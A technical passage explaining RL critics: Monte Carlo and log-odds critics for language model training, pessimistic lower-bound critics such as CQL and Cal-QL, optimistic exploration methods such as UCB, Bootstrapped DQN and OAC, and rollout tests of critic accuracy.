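VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with the average result of nine new continuations from each step and changes nothing else. The resulting estimates are unbiased but noisy, and between 70% and 90% of them were within 0.05 of the reference value. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO. Each round took longer, but VinePPO matched PPO's best result in about a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and two thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter one.

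Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2026. They estimated the chance of success at nine points in each response, using 128 continuations per point, and checked whether the critic's output moved in the same direction as this estimate between neighbouring points. In one response, the estimated chance of success fell by 0.992 after a false claim that an equation had only one solution, while the critic's output rose by 0.036. During training, the share of changes in which the two moved in the same direction fell from 50.34% to 45.91%, slightly worse than guessing.

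The critic's lag behind the actor doesn't explain this result. When Wang and colleagues fixed the actor and trained only the critic, the share was still just 50.51%. Noise in the reference values would pull the share towards 50%, but leaving out the noisiest comparisons raised it only to 51.19%. Bootstrapping isn't the cause either, because the critic trained on the final reward.

A more likely cause is that each response gives little information about its individual steps. Every token in a correct response has the same target of 1, including tokens in steps that made success less likely. The critic can only learn which steps matter by comparing many responses, but long partial responses rarely occur twice.

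TPPO (Tracking-Value PPO) changes how the critic represents values. For a fixed policy, Bayes' rule says that each new token multiplies the odds of success by

Pr(token | success) / Pr(token | failure)

TPPO's critic outputs the change in the log odds of success at each token, adds up the changes so far, and converts the sum into a probability. For example, if the chance of success is 50% and the next token is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds rise from 1 to 3 and the chance to 75%. The critic trains on the same final rewards as before, so nothing guarantees that each change is correct.

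TPPO raised the average mathematics score from 34.6 to 41.6 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5 to 45.9 for the 8-billion-parameter one. A standard critic with the same loss function also improved on PPO, but by less. With a fixed actor, however, TPPO's critic correctly predicted whether a step helped only 52.71% of the time, which is little better than chance.

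## Conservative critics, whose outputs are meant as lower bounds

Designers train a conservative critic to output a lower bound, a number that the true value should not fall below. They may therefore intend an output well under the true value, whereas for most critics in the earlier examples they wanted the output to equal the true value.

A lower bound is useful when an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its estimates. An agent that compares lower bounds chooses an action only if its estimated value is still high after a penalty for uncertainty.

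*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains the need for this penalty with an example in which the agent makes a single decision and rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose one action has a mean reward of 0.5 and 100 records, while ten other actions have a mean reward of 0 and one record each. The highest of the ten single rewards averages 1.54, so an agent that chooses the action with the highest average recorded reward picks one of the worthless actions about 97% of the time.

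Subtracting 3/√n from each average, where n is the number of records for that action, lowers the first action's average by 0.3, to about 0.2. It lowers each of the others by 3, so one of them ranks first only if its single reward is above about 3.2, which happens in fewer than 1% of datasets.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend this principle to tasks with several steps. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed number of steps. It starts at the last step and works backwards, doing the following at each one:

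1. It uses the data to estimate the expected reward plus the value of the next state.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), which is larger where the data say less about the action.
3. It limits the result to the range of returns that are still possible.
4. It chooses the action with the highest result and uses that result as the state's value one step earlier.

With probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty must be at least as large as the error in the first step's estimate for every state, action and time step at once, where ξ is a small number chosen by the designer. If so, the outputs at the last time step cannot exceed the true values. One time step earlier, the target uses these lower bounds and the method subtracts another penalty, so the result cannot be too high either. By the same argument, no output at any time step exceeds the true value of the policy that the method returns.

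Jin and colleagues also limit how much worse this policy can be than the best one:

V*(s) − Vπ(s) ≤ 2 × (the expected sum of Γ along the best policy's route)

If the best route has ten steps with a penalty of 0.1 each, the loss is at most 2, even if some other action has a penalty of 1,000. The dataset therefore needs to cover only the best policy's actions well. For problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

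When values are stored in a table, the penalty can depend directly on the number of records, n. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) describes a version in which the penalty is a constant divided by √n. If the constant is 20, the penalty is 20 for one record, 10 for four and 1 for 400. An action with no records gets the same penalty as an action with one.

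### The penalty in conservative Q-learning

Counting records doesn't work when actions are continuous, because the same action rarely occurs twice. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's training loss instead. Their method, CQL, pushes down the outputs for actions that a policy μ would choose and pushes up the outputs for actions in the data. If πβ is the behaviour policy, which collected the data, and y is the usual target, the loss in one state is

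α[Σ μ(a)Q(a) − Σ πβ(a)Q(a)] + ½ Σ πβ(a)[Q(a) − y(a)]²

The sums run over actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With a separate table entry for each action, the loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to Q(a) is zero:

α[μ(a) − πβ(a)] + πβ(a)[Q(a) − y(a)] = 0

Solving for Q(a) gives

Q(a) = y(a) − α[μ(a)/πβ(a) − 1]

CQL therefore lowers an action's value if μ chooses it more often than the behaviour policy did, and raises it if μ chooses it less often. Suppose the behaviour policy took the first of two actions 80% of the time, while the agent's policy π takes it 20% of the time. Let μ equal π, let α be 1, and suppose both actions have a correct target of 10. The last column shows a simpler version of the method, which pushes down the policy's actions without pushing up the recorded ones:

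| | Share in the data | Share under π | Target | CQL | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 10.75 | 9.75 |
| Second action | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Average under π | | | 10 | 7.75 | 6.75 |

CQL raises the estimated value of the first action by 0.75 and lowers that of the second by 3. Its estimate of the state's value under π therefore falls by 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 2.25. The resulting 7.75 is a lower bound on the state's value, but the estimate of 10.75 for the first action is too high. The simpler version gives a lower bound for both actions, but its estimate of the state's value is 1 lower than CQL's.

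The reduction in the state's value is always α times

Σ [π(a) − πβ(a)]²/πβ(a)

which is a measure of the difference between two distributions called the Pearson χ² divergence. It can't be negative, and *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that it is zero when the two policies match.

Bootstrapping accumulates these reductions, just as it accumulates maximization bias. At γ = 0.99, a reduction of 2.25 in every state on a long path makes the value of the first state 225 too low.

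The penalty also distorts comparisons between actions. In the example, both actions are worth 10, yet the critic's outputs for them differ by 3.75. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, CQL widens the gap in output between recorded actions and the actions it penalises. The wider gap helps an offline agent by keeping the policy near the data, but it no longer measures the return the agent would lose by switching actions.

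### When the bound holds

The result for the state depends on penalising the policy the agent follows. If μ stays at (0.2, 0.8) but the agent takes the two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the same outputs give 0.9 × 10.75 + 0.1 × 7 = 10.375, which is too high.

This matters in practice because the usual version of CQL computes μ from the critic, giving more probability to actions with higher outputs. μ therefore changes as the critic does, and the actor lags behind. Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimate of a state's value is still a lower bound if the actor stays close enough to μ, so they gave the actor a lower learning rate than the critic.

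Limited data can also break the bound. Suppose chance makes both targets in the example 3 too high. With α = 1, the penalty removes 2.25, so the state's value is still 0.75 too high. Offsetting the full error requires an α of at least 1.33. Sampling error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so four times as much data would halve the error, and an α of about 0.67 would be enough.

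The theorem's general threshold for α grows with the sampling error and falls as π moves away from πβ. If the two policies are identical, the penalty is zero, and no value of α can offset sampling error. A CQL critic can therefore overestimate the value of a policy that copies the data because the recorded rewards happened to be high.

The basic proof covers only states in the dataset and assumes the critic is a table. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear critics and some neural networks, where α must also be large enough to outweigh approximation error, but they leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. The minimum α depends on the variability of rewards and transitions, which is unknown, so they tune α automatically in continuous tasks and set it by hand in Atari games.

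In *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023) argue that CQL still overestimates values in states slightly different from those in the data. They trained a variant on states with added noise, and it scored higher than CQL on most of their datasets. Those scores don't show whether CQL's values were too high in the unfamiliar states.

### For every action, on average, or with high probability

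"Lower bound" can refer to several guarantees. When the bound holds for every action, the true value of any state-action pair it covers is at least as high as the critic's output. Pessimistic value iteration and the simpler version of CQL give this guarantee when their conditions hold.

CQL guarantees only that the critic's average output under the policy is no higher than the state's true value. The output for a single action, such as the 10.75 in the example, may still be above that action's true value. The advantage of this weaker guarantee is that the estimate of the state's value is less pessimistic.

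A high-probability bound describes how often the guarantee would hold if the dataset were collected repeatedly. With ξ = 0.05, all the outputs of pessimistic value iteration are valid lower bounds in at least 95% of datasets. In the remaining datasets, any number of outputs may be too high. CQL's guarantee for the policy's average value is also probabilistic when the data are limited.

### Measured gaps in Hopper

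To test the bound, Kumar and colleagues compared the average value that each critic predicted with the discounted return of its policy. They used three Hopper datasets, which contain data from a medium-quality policy, from several policies, or from a medium-quality policy and an expert. A positive number means that the critic overestimated:

| Dataset | CQL | Simpler version | Minimum of 2 critics | Minimum of 20 critics | BEAR |
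|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −7.48 | −156.70 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4.32 |
| Several policies | −10.93 | −22.87 | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399.46 |
| Medium and expert | −43.20 | −151.36 | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 65.93 |

Only the two versions of CQL underestimated the true return on all three datasets, and the simpler version always did so by more. For scale, a Hopper agent that earns 3,300 points evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted return of about 330 at γ = 0.99.

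These averages over the states in the dataset are consistent with the theorem but don't test whether the bound holds in each state. BEAR restricts the policy without penalising the critic's outputs. On the medium-quality data, its estimates were closer to the true return than CQL's, but they were too high.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether CQL favours recorded actions in practice. In each state, they subtracted the output for the recorded action from the highest output among randomly drawn actions. The difference was generally negative for CQL but positive for BEAR. On expert data, BEAR's difference kept rising until the policy got worse.

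CQL's low estimates didn't lead to poor policies. When trained on 1% of a DQN agent's experience, CQL scored 61.1 in the Atari game Breakout, while the better of two other methods scored 11.0.

### Lower bounds from an ensemble

The minimum of two critics, which TD3 uses to limit overestimation, can become a stronger penalty if the agent has more critics. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested this with SAC-N, a version of SAC that takes the minimum of N critics. If the critics' outputs for an action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the minimum is on average about

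m − cσ

where c depends on N. Their approximation gives c ≈ 0.60 for two critics, 1.56 for ten, 2.25 for 50 and 3.03 for 500. The penalty grows slowly, and going from ten critics to 500 does not even double it.

The minimum works as a penalty for uncertainty if the critics agree on recorded actions and disagree elsewhere. An and colleagues found this pattern with ten critics on medium-quality HalfCheetah data. Throughout training, the gap between the critics' average output and their minimum was much larger for random actions than for the behaviour policy's actions, and adding critics widened this difference.

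But disagreement between critics is only an indirect sign of error, and the theory gives no guarantee like CQL's. In the Hopper measurements, the minimum failed badly as a bound, with overestimates in the thousands or more even for 20 critics. An and colleagues found that SAC-N needed 500 critics to learn stably from the medium-quality Hopper data. With enough critics, SAC-N outperformed CQL on many tasks.

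They traced the need for so many critics to similarities in how the outputs change with the action. Suppose an action consists of two numbers, and all critics give the same value for a recorded action. If increasing the first number by 1 raises every critic's output by 3, the outputs are still equal at the new action. Taking the minimum then applies no penalty there, although the data may contain no similar action. Adding critics helps only if some of them have a different slope in that direction.

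Their second method, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a training term that makes these slopes differ between critics. EDAC needed up to ten times fewer critics than SAC-N. The added term creates disagreement around recorded actions without adding data, so the size of EDAC's penalty depends partly on the term's strength and does not directly measure how much evidence is missing.

### Cal-QL and the cost of very low values

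An offline agent can still perform well when its values are far too low, as long as they rank the actions well. The scale of the values matters once the agent starts to collect new data. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai et al., 2023) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset and then continue training online.

In one test, a robot had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, using camera images. CQL, implicit Q-learning and two other methods all reached a normalised return of about 0.5 after offline training. When training continued online, CQL's performance dropped at first, and the agent needed a lot of new experience to recover its offline performance. The other three methods improved slowly.

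CQL's average output was far below the true value at the end of offline training. It rose sharply when online training began, and performance recovered while the values moved to the correct range. Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to comparing corrected values with uncorrected ones. Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 10, but the critic outputs −30 for it. The agent explores an action worth only 2, and training raises the critic's output for that action towards 2. The worse action now looks better by about 32, so the actor switches to it.

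To prevent this, their method, Cal-QL (calibrated Q-learning), stops the penalty from pushing values below those of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. They call a critic calibrated if, in every state in the dataset, its average output under the agent's policy is at least the reference policy's true value, Vref(s). In the part of CQL's loss that pushes values down, Cal-QL replaces

Q(s, a) with max(Q(s, a), Vref(s))

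If the output is above Vref(s), the penalty lowers it as before. Below Vref(s), the maximum no longer depends on the output, so the penalty has no effect on it. In tasks that end, the agent can estimate Vref(s) from the recorded rewards that followed the state, without bootstrapping.

If the reference policy is worth 5 in the example, the estimate for the usual action stays at about 5 or more, and the action worth 2 no longer looks better. An action worth 7 could still replace the better action worth 10. Calibration therefore limits how bad the new choice can be but doesn't rule out a mistake.

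Cal-QL performed better than earlier methods on 9 of 11 fine-tuning tasks. Nakamoto and colleagues point out that a neural network cannot satisfy the condition exactly for every state-action pair, although their change was enough on average over the states in the data. The estimate of Vref(s) can also be wrong. For example, if a state occurs only once, in a lucky episode that returned 10, the penalty stops pushing the Q-value down at 10, even though the behaviour policy averages 5 from that state.

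When both conditions hold, an observer can learn more from a calibrated output than from an ordinary lower bound. If the average output for a state is 7, the reference policy is worth at most 7 in that state and the agent's policy is worth at least 7.

### Choosing the amount of pessimism

The right penalty strength, α, depends on the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert and random data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah and found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random data grew. The penalty's formula suggests one reason. If the policy always takes the expert's action, CQL lowers that action's value by α when the action makes up half of the records in a state, and by 9α when it makes up a tenth. An α that suits one mixture can therefore be far too strong for another.

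The number of critics in an ensemble is a similar setting, but increasing it takes a lot of computation. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble for stable performance, and describes the minimum of the critics' outputs as a conservative estimate of the expected return. That minimum is lower than the average output, but the Hopper results suggest it is not necessarily lower than the true return.

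Another option is to use pessimism only for choosing actions. For their pessimistic auxiliary policy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute a lower estimate by taking the average of two critics' outputs and subtracting a multiple of half the difference between them. They set the multiple to 1 in every test, which makes the estimate equal to the smaller output. The agent uses this estimate to choose the direction in which it shifts its next action. The target then contains the critic's ordinary output for the shifted action, with no penalty.

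They also reduce the shift to zero over the course of training, reasoning that a better policy needs less pessimism. The critics' final outputs are therefore ordinary estimates, not lower bounds, even though the method is called pessimistic.

### What a low output can mean

A low output from a conservative critic may reflect a poor action, little data or a large penalty. If the penalty is 20/√n for an action with n records, an output of 5 could come from an action with 400 records and an estimated value of 6, or from one with four records and an estimated value of 15. The first action is probably mediocre, while the second may be excellent but has too few records for its estimate to be reliable.

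CQL's penalty doesn't separate thin data from unusual behaviour, because it depends on an action's share of the records and not on their number. Suppose the policy always takes the action in question and α is 1:

| Records of the action | Records of all actions in the state | Count-based penalty | CQL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 99 |

The data contain plenty of evidence about the action with 10,000 records, yet CQL lowers its value by 99 because the behaviour policy rarely took it. In a neural network, shared parameters spread these effects across similar states and actions, so the exact numbers apply only to a tabular critic. In either case, a low output from CQL doesn't show that the agent has too little evidence about an action or that the action would earn a low return.

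If the bound holds, a high output is more informative than a low one. A lower bound of 50 for an action means its true value is at least 50, whereas a lower bound of 5 is compatible with a true value of 5 or 500. With CQL, this reasoning applies to the policy's average value in a state, not to a single action.

Removing the visible penalty doesn't recover the agent's unpenalised estimate. The difference between an ensemble's average and minimum outputs is the penalty at the current action, but the penalties at later steps are already in the targets, so they have lowered the average too. If the minimum is 1 below the average at every step of a long path and γ is 0.99, the visible difference is 1, but the average is about 99 lower than it would be without the penalties.

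## Optimistic value estimates used for exploration

Under the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, an agent that can interact with its environment may add a bonus to its value estimates where data are scarce, so that it tries uncertain actions and learns their value. An offline agent cannot check its estimates this way, so a conservative critic outputs lower values where data are scarce.

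Suppose action A has averaged a reward of 0.6 over 100 trials and action B has averaged 0.4 over four. If the agent adds a bonus of 1/√n to the average of an action tried n times, A scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and B scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the agent tries B. It still expects an average reward of 0.4 from B. The score of 0.9 indicates how high that average could plausibly be.

If B keeps averaging 0.4, its score falls to 0.69 after eight more trials, and the agent goes back to A. It may occasionally return to B, but not after B's 25th trial, because B's score is at most 0.6 from then on and A's is always above 0.6. If the averages equal the true means, the extra trials of B reduce the total reward by at most 21 × 0.2 = 4.2. An agent without the bonus would avoid this loss by always choosing A. But if B's true mean were 0.8 and its first four results were low by chance, that agent would lose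 an average of 0.2 on every later trial.

### Why the bonus limits regret

Regret is the total expected reward that an agent loses by not always choosing the best action. An estimate plus a bonus is an upper confidence bound if the sum is at least as high as the true mean with high probability.

Suppose every estimate is within its bonus of the true mean, and each action's score is its estimate plus its bonus. The agent chooses the action with the highest score, so that score is at least as high as the best action's true mean. The chosen action's true mean is at most twice its bonus below that score. If the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has already tried the action, the chosen action's true mean is therefore at most 2/√n below the best action's.

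Each trial of a poor action shrinks its bonus, so the action can't cause large losses for long. The losses over N trials of one action total at most about 4√N. For 10,000 trials, this is 400, or an average of 0.04 per trial.

The bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n because the typical error of an average does too. But a fixed multiple of 1/√n is sometimes too small, and the agent may then abandon a good action after a few bad results. UCB1, a standard algorithm for choosing between actions with unknown mean rewards, makes the bonus grow slowly with the total number of trials, so the agent eventually retries neglected actions.

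An optimistic agent's loss depends on the bonuses of the actions it takes, and taking an action reduces its bonus. For the pessimistic agents of Jin and colleagues, the possible loss depended on the penalties along the best policy's trajectory, which an agent with a fixed dataset cannot reduce.

### Uncertainty many steps later

The simplest way to use optimism in a task with several steps is to start every entry in the critic's table too high. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, the designer can start every entry at 10, the highest possible value. Trying an action lowers its entry, which makes the untried actions look better. The step size determines how quickly the optimism fades. A step size of 0.1 removes a tenth of the gap to the target at each update, while a step size of 1/n, where n is the number of updates to that entry so far, including the current one, replaces the initial value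 at the first update.

R-max, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz, counts how many times the agent has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a set threshold, R-max treats the action as earning the highest possible reward forever. After that, it uses the recorded rewards and transitions. R-max plans ahead with these assumptions, so an action below the threshold also raises the values of the states that lead to it.

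Other methods add a bonus b to the target:

y = r + b(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Bootstrapping then carries the bonus back to earlier states. If an untried action ten steps away has a bonus of 1 and γ is 0.9, it can add about 0.35 to the value at the start. The agent may have taken the first action a thousand times, with its immediate outcome well established, yet that action's value is high because of uncertainty ten steps later.

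Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, use a row of seven states to illustrate why "deep exploration", their term for exploration that plans over several steps, matters. The agent starts in the middle and has three steps. It knows that the left end gives a small reward and the states in between give nothing, but it doesn't know the reward at the right end. The first two steps to the right earn nothing and provide no new information, so an agent that values only immediate information has no reason to take them.

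Optimistic algorithms with strong guarantees can still learn slowly. Osband and colleagues tested one such algorithm, UCRL2, on a short chain of states where moves to the right failed half the time. Its regret appeared to grow linearly over 2,000 episodes, which was consistent with its near-optimal theoretical bound. A later analysis of such tasks guaranteed only that the agent would have fewer than ten billion clearly suboptimal episodes on this chain.

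They also note that high initial values can work well on the chain, but that the right settings depend on the task and the idea is hard to extend to neural networks. In a network with shared parameters, lowering the value estimate for a tried action can also lower the estimates for untried actions, which removes their optimism before the agent tests them.

Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an optimistic agent's estimates must exceed the true values, but not by so much that they become inaccurate. They found that estimation error caused considerably more trouble in deep reinforcement learning than in tabular problems.

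### Bootstrapped DQN

Osband and colleagues' own method, Bootstrapped DQN, has no explicit bonus. Its network has ten heads that share the image-processing layers, and each head estimates a value for every action. Each head acts as a separate critic with its own target network. At the start of an episode, the agent picks one head at random and follows it until the episode ends.

Suppose the heads' estimates differ for an action the agent has never tried, and one head assigns it a high value. Bootstrapping carries this value back to earlier states through that head's own targets. When the agent picks this head for an episode, it moves toward the untried action from the start. If the action turns out to be poor, training lowers the estimate.

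Osband and colleagues tested this on chains of different lengths, where the best policy always moves right and earns 10. They calculated that an agent without deep exploration needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average to learn a chain of N states. For 30 states, that is more than 500,000 episodes, but each test run lasted only 2,000. Bootstrapped DQN was the only method tested whose learning time grew slowly with chain length. Variants that picked a new head at every step, or followed the majority vote of the heads, were ineffective even though they used the same network.

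On 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than DQN, although their best performance was roughly similar. In Montezuma's Revenge, Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but didn't learn properly from it, while DQN had found no reward after 200 million. In Frostbite, Bootstrapped DQN reached the second level much faster than DQN, but its performance then collapsed because the network was unstable.

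The method's name refers to the statistical bootstrap, which trains each estimate on a different sample of the data. But in the Atari tests, Osband and colleagues gave every head all the data because this worked about as well. The heads still differed because they started from different random weights and learned from different targets. Their disagreement about an untried action therefore reflects how randomly initialised networks happen to generalise.

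### Optimistic Actor-Critic

Taking the minimum of two critics, as TD3 and SAC do, can discourage exploration. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem pessimistic underexploration. If the minimum has a false peak at some action, the actor concentrates on that peak and rarely tries the distant actions that would reveal the mistake. Ciosek and colleagues found an example when they plotted SAC's estimates in six random states from the Ant task.

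Their agent, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), uses different estimates for exploring and learning. It calculates the average μ of two critics' outputs and half the difference between them, σ. The minimum of the two outputs is μ − σ and the maximum is μ + σ. In its main version, OAC uses these values:

| Purpose | Formula | Value if the critics output 50 and 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing how to explore | μ + 4.66σ | 55.5 |
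| Training the critics | μ − σ | 47 |
| Training the actor | μ − 3.65σ | 43.0 |

The upper bound of 55.5 is higher than either critic's output. Ciosek and colleagues chose the multipliers 4.66 and 3.65 by tuning for performance, so neither bound has a stated probability of being correct.

To explore, OAC shifts the actor's usual action in a direction that raises the upper bound on its value. A separate setting fixes the size of the shift, so the upper bound determines only the direction. With ordinary random noise, the agent would try actions on both sides of the usual action equally often, including the side that earlier versions of the policy have probably explored already.

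OAC never uses the upper bound in a training target. The bound affects the critics only through the data that the agent collects, so OAC can explore optimistically without adding that optimism to its value estimates.

In a task with a simulated humanoid, OAC scored 5,033 ± 147 and SAC scored 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals). Ciosek and colleagues hadn't tuned OAC's settings on this task. OAC did somewhat better than SAC in Ant and matched it in Walker2d, while the results in HalfCheetah varied too much to support a conclusion. When the researchers used a lower bound to choose the direction of the shift, performance fell in the humanoid task but changed little or not at all in the others, so optimism itself contributed little in most of these tasks.

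Two later methods change how far the agent may explore. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) removes OAC's limit on how much the exploring policy can differ from the learned one, and corrects the actor's training for the resulting change in the data. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains the actor itself on more optimistic values at first, then gradually removes the added optimism.

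### Choosing between optimism and pessimism

The best degree of optimism may depend on the task and the stage of training. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) introduces TOP, a method that lets the agent choose between an optimistic and a pessimistic setting before each episode. If the episode earns more reward than the previous one, TOP becomes more likely to pick the same setting again. Unlike OAC, TOP also uses the chosen setting in the critics' targets.

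TOP's critics predict a range of possible returns, as TQC's do. If two critics output 50 and 47 for the same point in that range, the optimistic setting uses their average, 48.5. The pessimistic setting uses 46.4, slightly below the minimum of 47 that TD3 would use.

The optimistic setting therefore adds no bonus for uncertainty. Moskovitz and colleagues call it optimistic because it does not correct the overestimation they expect in the average.

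They compared average returns after a million steps, over ten runs:

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 10,815 | 2,237 | 3,421 | 5,315 |
| OAC | 11,723 | 2,896 | 4,761 | 5,349 |
| TD3 | 9,566 | 3,390 | 4,242 | 5,386 |
| TD3 with TOP's type of critic | 11,170 | 3,392 | 5,642 | 5,003 |
| TOP | 13,144 | 3,688 | 6,336 | 5,899 |

TOP scored highest in all four tasks, but part of its advantage came from the type of critic. In Ant, changing only the critics accounted for about two thirds of TOP's improvement over TD3. In Humanoid, OAC led SAC by 34 points here, much less than in Ciosek and colleagues' test, which used four training steps per environment step.

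With a fixed setting, optimism worked better in HalfCheetah and pessimism worked better in Hopper. TOP matched the better choice in both. The HalfCheetah and Hopper results fit the earlier tests of TD3, where taking the minimum helped in Hopper but not in HalfCheetah. In Ant, TOP became more pessimistic until about halfway through training and then more optimistic.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues also called a single critic's ordinary output "optimistic" and mixed it with the minimum of two critics. They decided which of two proposed actions got the pessimistic estimate by checking which produced the smaller temporal-difference error. As in TOP's optimistic setting, no term grows with uncertainty.

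Theoretical work has found another problem with optimistic actor-critic agents. Suppose a critic outputs 7, a valid upper bound, for a policy worth 6. If the actor improves until its policy is worth 8 and the critic hasn't changed, 7 is now too low. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) shows that a critic that tracks a changing policy is guaranteed to be optimistic only for the policy at its last update. Its solution is to train the critic towards the value of the best policy, which doesn't change, and to update the critic rarely so that the actor can catch up. The drawback is that the actor must partly unlearn its old policy after each critic update.

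### BRO and the size of the critic

*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduced BRO, an agent based on SAC that combines two kinds of optimism. BRO uses the average of two critics in the target instead of their minimum. It also adds a second actor that explores by following an upper bound, while the ordinary actor supplies the actions for the targets. The critic has about five million parameters, roughly seven times the usual number for SAC, and relies on layer normalisation, weight penalties and periodic resets for stability.

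Removing the exploring actor lowered performance by about 10%. Restoring the minimum hurt performance more and was among the three most harmful changes tested, along with using a smaller critic and making fewer updates. With a critic of 26.3 million parameters, optimistic exploration no longer improved performance.

Whether the agent can safely drop the minimum depends on the network. Nauman and colleagues compared three kinds of network on the difficult simulated dog tasks, using BRO's other settings for all of them:

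| Network | Final return | Average critic output | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's network | 763.5 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Network with spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Ordinary network | 167 | 120,000 | 60 million |

With the ordinary network, the average output was far above any possible return. Nauman and colleagues conclude that BRO's regularisation prevents overestimation even without the minimum. An average output of 58 is plausible for these tasks, but they did not compare it with the returns from the same states, so smaller errors could remain.

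### Deliberate optimism and maximization bias

Optimism and maximization bias both raise value estimates, but van Hasselt's 2010 roulette experiment distinguished them. An initial value of $0 was optimistic because no bet is worth more than that, yet Q-learning still valued the bets at almost $10 after 100,000 trials. An exploration bonus of $10/√n, where n is the number of trials, would have shrunk to about 3 cents by then.

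Van Hasselt and colleagues also distinguished exploration bonuses from maximization bias in 2016. An exploration bonus is highest before the agent has learned about an action, whereas maximization bias appears only after updates. They describe the result of this bias as "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty", which may draw the agent to places where it has little left to learn.

A designer can encourage exploration without relying on maximization bias. Van Hasselt points out that starting Double Q-learning with high values makes it optimistic about actions with few updates, without adding maximization bias. Bootstrapped DQN uses Double DQN's target to reduce the bias and explores using differences between its heads.

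The number of times an agent has tried an action isn't always enough to tell deliberate optimism from overestimation bias. A familiar action can have a high value because of an exploration bonus many steps later, which disappears once the agent has explored those steps. The relevant data therefore include data on the later steps as well as on the action itself. Roulette has only one state, so no unexplored later step could justify the high values.

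Approximation error in a neural critic can also act like deliberate optimism. When the critic happens to overrate an untried action, an online agent tries that action, and the resulting data reduce the error. Maximization bias can also partly correct itself this way. In his grid experiment, van Hasselt notes that the agent chose overestimated actions more often, which can reduce the overestimation.

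Accidental errors in a critic's estimates are an unreliable way to explore. Suppose a familiar action is worth 5 and an untried one is worth 8. If the critic outputs 12 for the untried action, the agent tries it and discovers that it is better, but if the critic outputs 2, the agent may never try it. A bonus of 4, based on how few times the action has been tried, would raise the 2 to 6, so the agent would try the action in either case.

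OAC's bonus doesn't provide the same protection, because it depends on disagreement between two neural critics. If both output 2 for the untried action, σ is zero and the upper bound is also 2, which is 6 below the true value.

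## Checking a critic against true returns

The direct test of a critic is to run the policy and compare the critic's outputs with the returns that follow. Each run is called a rollout. Comparing two critics with each other doesn't show that either is accurate, because both can be wrong even when they agree.

### The rollout test

1. Stop training and save the critic and the policy.
2. Sample a set of states, along with an action for each state if the critic values actions.
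3. Start from each sampled state, take the sampled action, and follow the policy from then on.
4. Add up the rewards, with the same discount factor, clipping and bonuses as in training.
5. If outcomes depend on chance, repeat the run several times and average the returns.
6. Subtract the average return from the critic's output, then report the mean and the spread of the differences.

A miniature version with four states could look like this:

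| State | Critic's output | Average return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50 | +2 |
| 2 | 40 | 43 | −3 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 | +10 |
| 4 | 30 | 31 | −1 |

The critic overestimates the true return by 2 on average, but the error has a standard deviation of about 5, so its estimate for a single state can be much further off.

In their 2022 study of the Bellman error, Fujimoto and colleagues sampled 1,000 state-action pairs from 50,000 transitions, reset a robot simulator to each pair, and ran the policy for 1,000 steps. Because the simulator and the policy were deterministic, one run per pair gave an almost exact true value. They divided the critic's average absolute error by the policy's average true value, so a result of 0.1 means the error was 10% of that average.

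Resetting to an arbitrary state usually requires a simulator. Without one, a tester can still compute the return from every state the agent reaches during ordinary episodes, as van Hasselt and colleagues did for DQN.

### Choices that change the result

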